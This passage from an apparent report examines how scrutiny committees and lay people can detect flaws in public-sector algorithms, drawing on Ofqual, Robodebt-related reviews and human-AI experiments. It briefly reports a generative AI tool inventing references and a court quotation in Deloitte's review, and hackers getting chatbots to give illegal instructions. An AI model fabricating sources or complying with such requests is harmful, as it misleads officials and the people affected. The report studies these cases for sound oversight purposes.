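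Oakland's law covers only surveillance technology, so a scoring tool for benefit claims might never reach the commission if the department did not consider it surveillance.

### The exam algorithm and the confidentiality agreement

Independent advisers are useful to a committee only if they can talk to it. In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to work out grades by other means. For most subjects it used a statistical formula, which worked roughly like this:

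1. Ofqual took the spread of grades that a school had achieved in a subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted the spread if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. Teachers ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest.
4. The formula gave the top grades to the highest-ranked pupils, and so on down the list.

An outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was unlikely to get it. Very small classes, which were more common in private schools, received their teachers' grades instead, and these tended to be more generous. When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades.

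In April the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experienced statisticians for its advisory group. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society thought the agreement would stop them from discussing the model in public even after the results came out, and proposed changes. It waited 55 days for an answer, and the two statisticians never joined.

Ofqual had a good reason for secrecy before results day, because a leak could have told schools their grades early, but that reason disappeared once pupils had their results. An adviser who cannot speak afterwards can improve a system privately but cannot tell a parliamentary committee that the regulator ignored a warning. The confidentiality agreement also gave the public less reason to trust the advisers who did sign, however good their advice was.

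In July the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish its model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual released the full technical details only on results day, in a document of more than 300 pages. No one can know whether the two statisticians would have persuaded Ofqual to change the formula. But if the committee had received the model in July, it could have asked them, or anyone else, what would happen to a bright pupil at a struggling school.

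### Deloitte's invented references

Consultants have a different problem, because the organisation under review usually chooses and pays them. PwC's unwelcome report on Robodebt never reached the department that paid for it. In Amsterdam, Deloitte approved a model that the city later abandoned, although nothing suggests the fee influenced the approval.

In 2025 Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the Australian system for job seekers that the Ombudsman also investigated. The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found references in the published version to academic works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had helped to end Robodebt.

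In October the department published a corrected version, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI model in preparing the review. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

That may be correct, and Deloitte did criticise the system's defects and the difficulty of tracing its rules back to the legislation. But readers can no longer tell which criticisms came from careful work. A department that wanted to dismiss them would have a good excuse, and the job seekers whose payments the system stops would lose out.

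Deloitte's clients at the department either did not check the references or did not notice that they were false. Rudge could spot the false references because the department had published the review and he knew the literature. A committee without his knowledge can still pick ten footnotes from any expert report and ask its support officer to find the originals. If it receives a consultant's report on a system, it should also ask who chose the consultant, who set the questions, and whether the consultant is free to answer the committee's questions.

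## Experiments on whether non-specialists can spot a flawed system

Many scrutiny bodies have no independent adviser, so a lot depends on what their members notice. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving members of the public a model's output and checking whether they catch its mistakes. Participants in these experiments usually act as caseworkers, handling one case at a time with the model's help. A committee has to judge the whole system, so the results don't transfer directly.

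### Flats with too many bathrooms

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model added a fixed sum for each feature, such as $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom. The experiments varied whether people saw these sums or only the predicted price, and whether the model used two features or eight.

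In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the last two flats were traps because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, an oddity the model could not detect. The model valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. On the other trap, a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, every group that had a model did worse on average than the group without one, although the model helped with ordinary flats.

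The second experiment used lower prices and gave much the same result. In the third, people priced every flat before learning there was a model, and seeing the workings no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some people saw a message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's price, and seeing the workings again made no significant difference. The researchers think the extra figures had distracted people from looking at the flat.

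These models were simple, but so are many public-sector risk scores, which makes the result less dated than its age suggests. It has little bearing on generative AI, which has no short list of weights that people could inspect.

Committees can still benefit from seeing a system's workings. The researchers designed the trap flats after seeing from the model's weights that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They had time, they knew what to look for, and they were not trying to price flats. A committee with an adviser is in a similar position. Its members could also copy the third experiment by writing down how they would treat a few invented claimants before reading how the system treats them.

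### Rating a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Each judged 25 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. About half the participants also saw a risk score from a trained model that was about as accurate as those in American courts. Given one defendant who missed trial or was arrested again and one who did neither, such a model gives the first a higher risk score about two times in three.

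People with the score wrongly rated 14.8% of the defendants who did not break the terms as likely to break them, compared with 17.7% for people without it. The score alone had an error rate of 10.1%, so people made its advice worse by adjusting it. They were also 36% more likely to raise the score for a Black defendant than for a white one.

Participants' ratings of the score were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been on their 25 cases. This is weak evidence against lay scrutiny, because nobody had told them what the defendants went on to do, so they had almost nothing to base a rating on. The experiment also did not test whether people can tell a good model from a broken one, since all participants used the same model and its accuracy varied only because each person had a different sample of cases.

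In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting a score, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. One group learned the outcome after every case, but its members still could not tell how accurate the score was, and they predicted worse than people who were only shown the score. Many of them had started to guess 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was a yes or no.

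Neither experiment gave participants a running total. A table showing how many flagged people had broken the terms would have given participants the answer they were struggling to work out, and a committee can ask for one. The experiments suggest that watching a few cases go through the system, as councillors might at a demonstration, is a poor substitute for such a table.

The most successful way to present the score was to ask people for their own prediction first. Accuracy rose only from 0.774 to 0.782, where 1 is perfect, but the racial gap in how strongly the score pushed predictions upwards shrank by more than 80%.

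### Warnings and professional experience

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk score but required that it come with a notice about its limitations. Green and Chen doubt that this is much protection, because their participants could not tell when to discount the advice they were given. The message about bathrooms worked better, but it named the flat and the problem, whereas a general caution that "the tool may be inaccurate" gives people nothing to check.

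*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. In the study, 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. They showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the recommendations and chart than when deciding alone, but the chart improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the charts with random numbers. The study therefore shows that people can respond to a bias warning, but somebody would still have to produce an accurate one.

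Experience may help at least some people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters who checked an AI's suggested candidates reduced its gender bias but did not remove it. On a measure where higher is fairer, the AI's suggestions scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' choices from them 0.791, and the recruiters' searches without the AI 0.813.

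Checking the cases where a system is most likely to be wrong can be better than checking every output. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that marked students' tests, and most began by marking all the tests again. Some then proposed concentrating on the tests the AI was most likely to have marked wrongly, such as those with no marks or full marks, and on students it had given failing marks. A committee can't recheck thousands of benefit claims, but it could ask to see the 20 with the highest scores and 20 just above the threshold.

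### Danish councillors reading performance figures

Politicians also interpret figures in light of their opinions. In November 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to join a survey experiment, and 954 did. Each saw made-up figures for two schools or two road maintenance suppliers, with 84% of people satisfied with one and 75% with the other, and had to say which had performed better.

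The figures were raw counts, so the councillors had to work out percentages to see, for example, that a school with 168 satisfied parents out of 200 did better than one with 375 out of 500. The researchers called the suppliers "A" and "B" for some councillors, and "public" and "private" for others. They had already asked everyone whether they preferred public or private services.

| What the councillors saw | Share who answered correctly |
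|---|---|
| Suppliers called A and B | 73–77% |
| Public and private suppliers, with a result that suited their views | 84–98% |
| Public and private suppliers, with a result most at odds with their views | 38–61% |

There were only two possible answers, so the worst of these groups did worse than they would have by guessing. The councillors could evidently do the arithmetic, since about three-quarters answered correctly when the labels meant nothing to them.

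A third experiment tested whether more evidence would help. All 954 councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation service, using figures for one, three or five kinds of injury that all pointed the same way. When the private service was better, the gap in correct answers between its supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. This was mainly because supporters became better at finding the answer they liked, while opponents barely changed. The gap also grew when the public service was better, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a sample of 1,006 Danish citizens tested two years later, people's views also influenced their answers, but extra figures did not widen the gap.

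The researchers had told the councillors that the figures were invented, so a wrong answer had no consequences, and some may have answered in support of their own side. Others may have relied on what they already believed about public and private services. Still, the finding applies quite directly to a council that buys a scoring tool from a private company. A councillor who favours outsourcing may misread a bad result that they would have spotted in a table about A and B, and giving them more documents would not fix this.

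Having to explain their reasoning may not help politicians either. Christensen and Moynihan tested this with Danish local politicians and members of the public, using figures on schools and elder care. Having to justify how they read the figures made the public less biased, but not the politicians. The effect on the public came mainly from people with a strong interest in politics, so Christensen and Moynihan suspect that the politicians resist because of their job, not because of the kind of person who takes it.

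The councillors answered individually. A committee with members from both sides has an advantage over them, because at least one member probably wants to find the flaw, and people in this experiment read results they welcomed very accurately. The chair could also ask officers to present the first comparison without saying which system is the council's own.

### When users find what experts missed

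Lay people do much better when they can try a system for themselves. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how ordinary users notice harmful behaviour in a system and investigate it together. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), expert audits often miss serious problems that users quickly detect once a system is running. Like the Lake District sheep farmers, these users know things about their own circumstances that experts don't.

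Companies have started to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their AI systems. In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty to members of the public who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm. At a hacking conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tried to make chatbots misbehave, and got instructions for illegal activities. Few of them were lay people in the way that members of a council committee are.

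Much of this research starts from harms that users found, so it cannot show how many they missed. It also mostly concerns products whose output users can see and test repeatedly. Someone who suspects that an image tool treats dark-skinned people badly can upload 20 photographs, but a benefit claimant cannot run such a test.

A committee could close some of this gap by asking for a test copy of a scoring tool. Members could then alter one detail of an invented claim and see whether the score changes, much as journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model.

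### AI tools that help people question a system

AI can make this kind of testing more productive. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from other AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of approaches.

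However, the auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with few changes, and the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what the auditors tried next. Four specialists who reviewed the results wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could repeat each failure, and how reliable the agents were. A councillor given an AI-written list of faults should ask the same questions.

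Reading a file with AI help may be closer to a committee's normal work. Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) checked debt cases for requirements such as the right address and a sworn declaration. When the AI's advice was wrong, reviewers who had it tended to catch slightly fewer of the problems than those working without it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people were less likely to correct an AI's suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

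These studies suggest using AI to generate questions and getting the answers from people and documents. If an assistant wrongly flags a tool for ignoring irregular wages, the committee wastes one question, but a false assurance that the tool handles them well could stop the committee from asking at all.

### What citizens' juries weighed

Two English citizens' juries gave non-specialists far more support than any of the experiments above. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 with 18 people each. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, and paid them £500 each for five days. The jurors heard expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, could question all of them, and discussed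 the issues in small groups. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

The jurors considered three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B matched an expert and explained them partly. System C beat the expert and gave no explanation. They voted on which system to use in each of four situations.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
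|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, most jurors were happy to do without an explanation. One Coventry group said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations, partly so that people could find and correct bias.

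During recruitment, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved, yet most later chose the unexplained system for hospitals. Because the two questions were different, the answers don't show how far anyone changed their mind. The study is better evidence that people with time and good information make distinctions that a survey would miss.

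The juries did not test whether people can find a flaw. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, and the jurors had no reason to dispute those levels. A scrutiny committee may get a claim like "beyond human expert" from the supplier, and its most important question may be whether that claim is true. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman) also used juries to have citizens weigh competing values, and Amsterdam's citizen panel did something similar when it called Smart Check disproportionate. Such work is valuable, but it depends on somebody else having checked the facts.

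### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have given a real scrutiny committee the file on a flawed system. The Danish study tested real politicians, but individually and with invented figures about public services. The juries worked in groups and had witnesses and time, but there was no flaw for them to find.

A committee probably has some advantages that the experiments leave out. Half of the people in Green and Chen's first study finished within 12 minutes, while a committee can take months and invite witnesses. It can also pool its members' judgements. Daish and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which non-experts outperformed an algorithm at predicting reoffending, but Green and Chen point out that only the participants' combined answers did better than the algorithm, while individuals did worse. A committee does not just average its members' opinions,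 however, and Daish and colleagues also cite evidence that a close-knit group may put agreement ahead of accuracy.

Other omissions make the experiments easier than real committee work. Participants receive everything the researchers want them to have, whereas a real committee may not get documents such as legal memos. Participants also don't have to criticise a cabinet led by their own party. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether a real committee would do better or worse than the participants.

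A council association could easily learn more by giving the same invented file to 40 groups of councillors at training days. The file would contain a fixed rule that is obviously unjust and a risk score described as "90% accurate". Groups would get the false-positive figures only if they asked. Half the groups, chosen at random, would have an adviser. With so few groups, the experiment could detect only a large difference between those with and without an adviser, but the organisers would learn how many groups asked for the figures and what they did with them.

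Researchers can also run trials in live public services. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which child protection teams could see a risk score for some referred children and not for others. A training exercise would still not show the effect of party loyalty, because its findings would not embarrass any cabinet. To test this, the organisers would need councillors to review a system their own council was about to buy.
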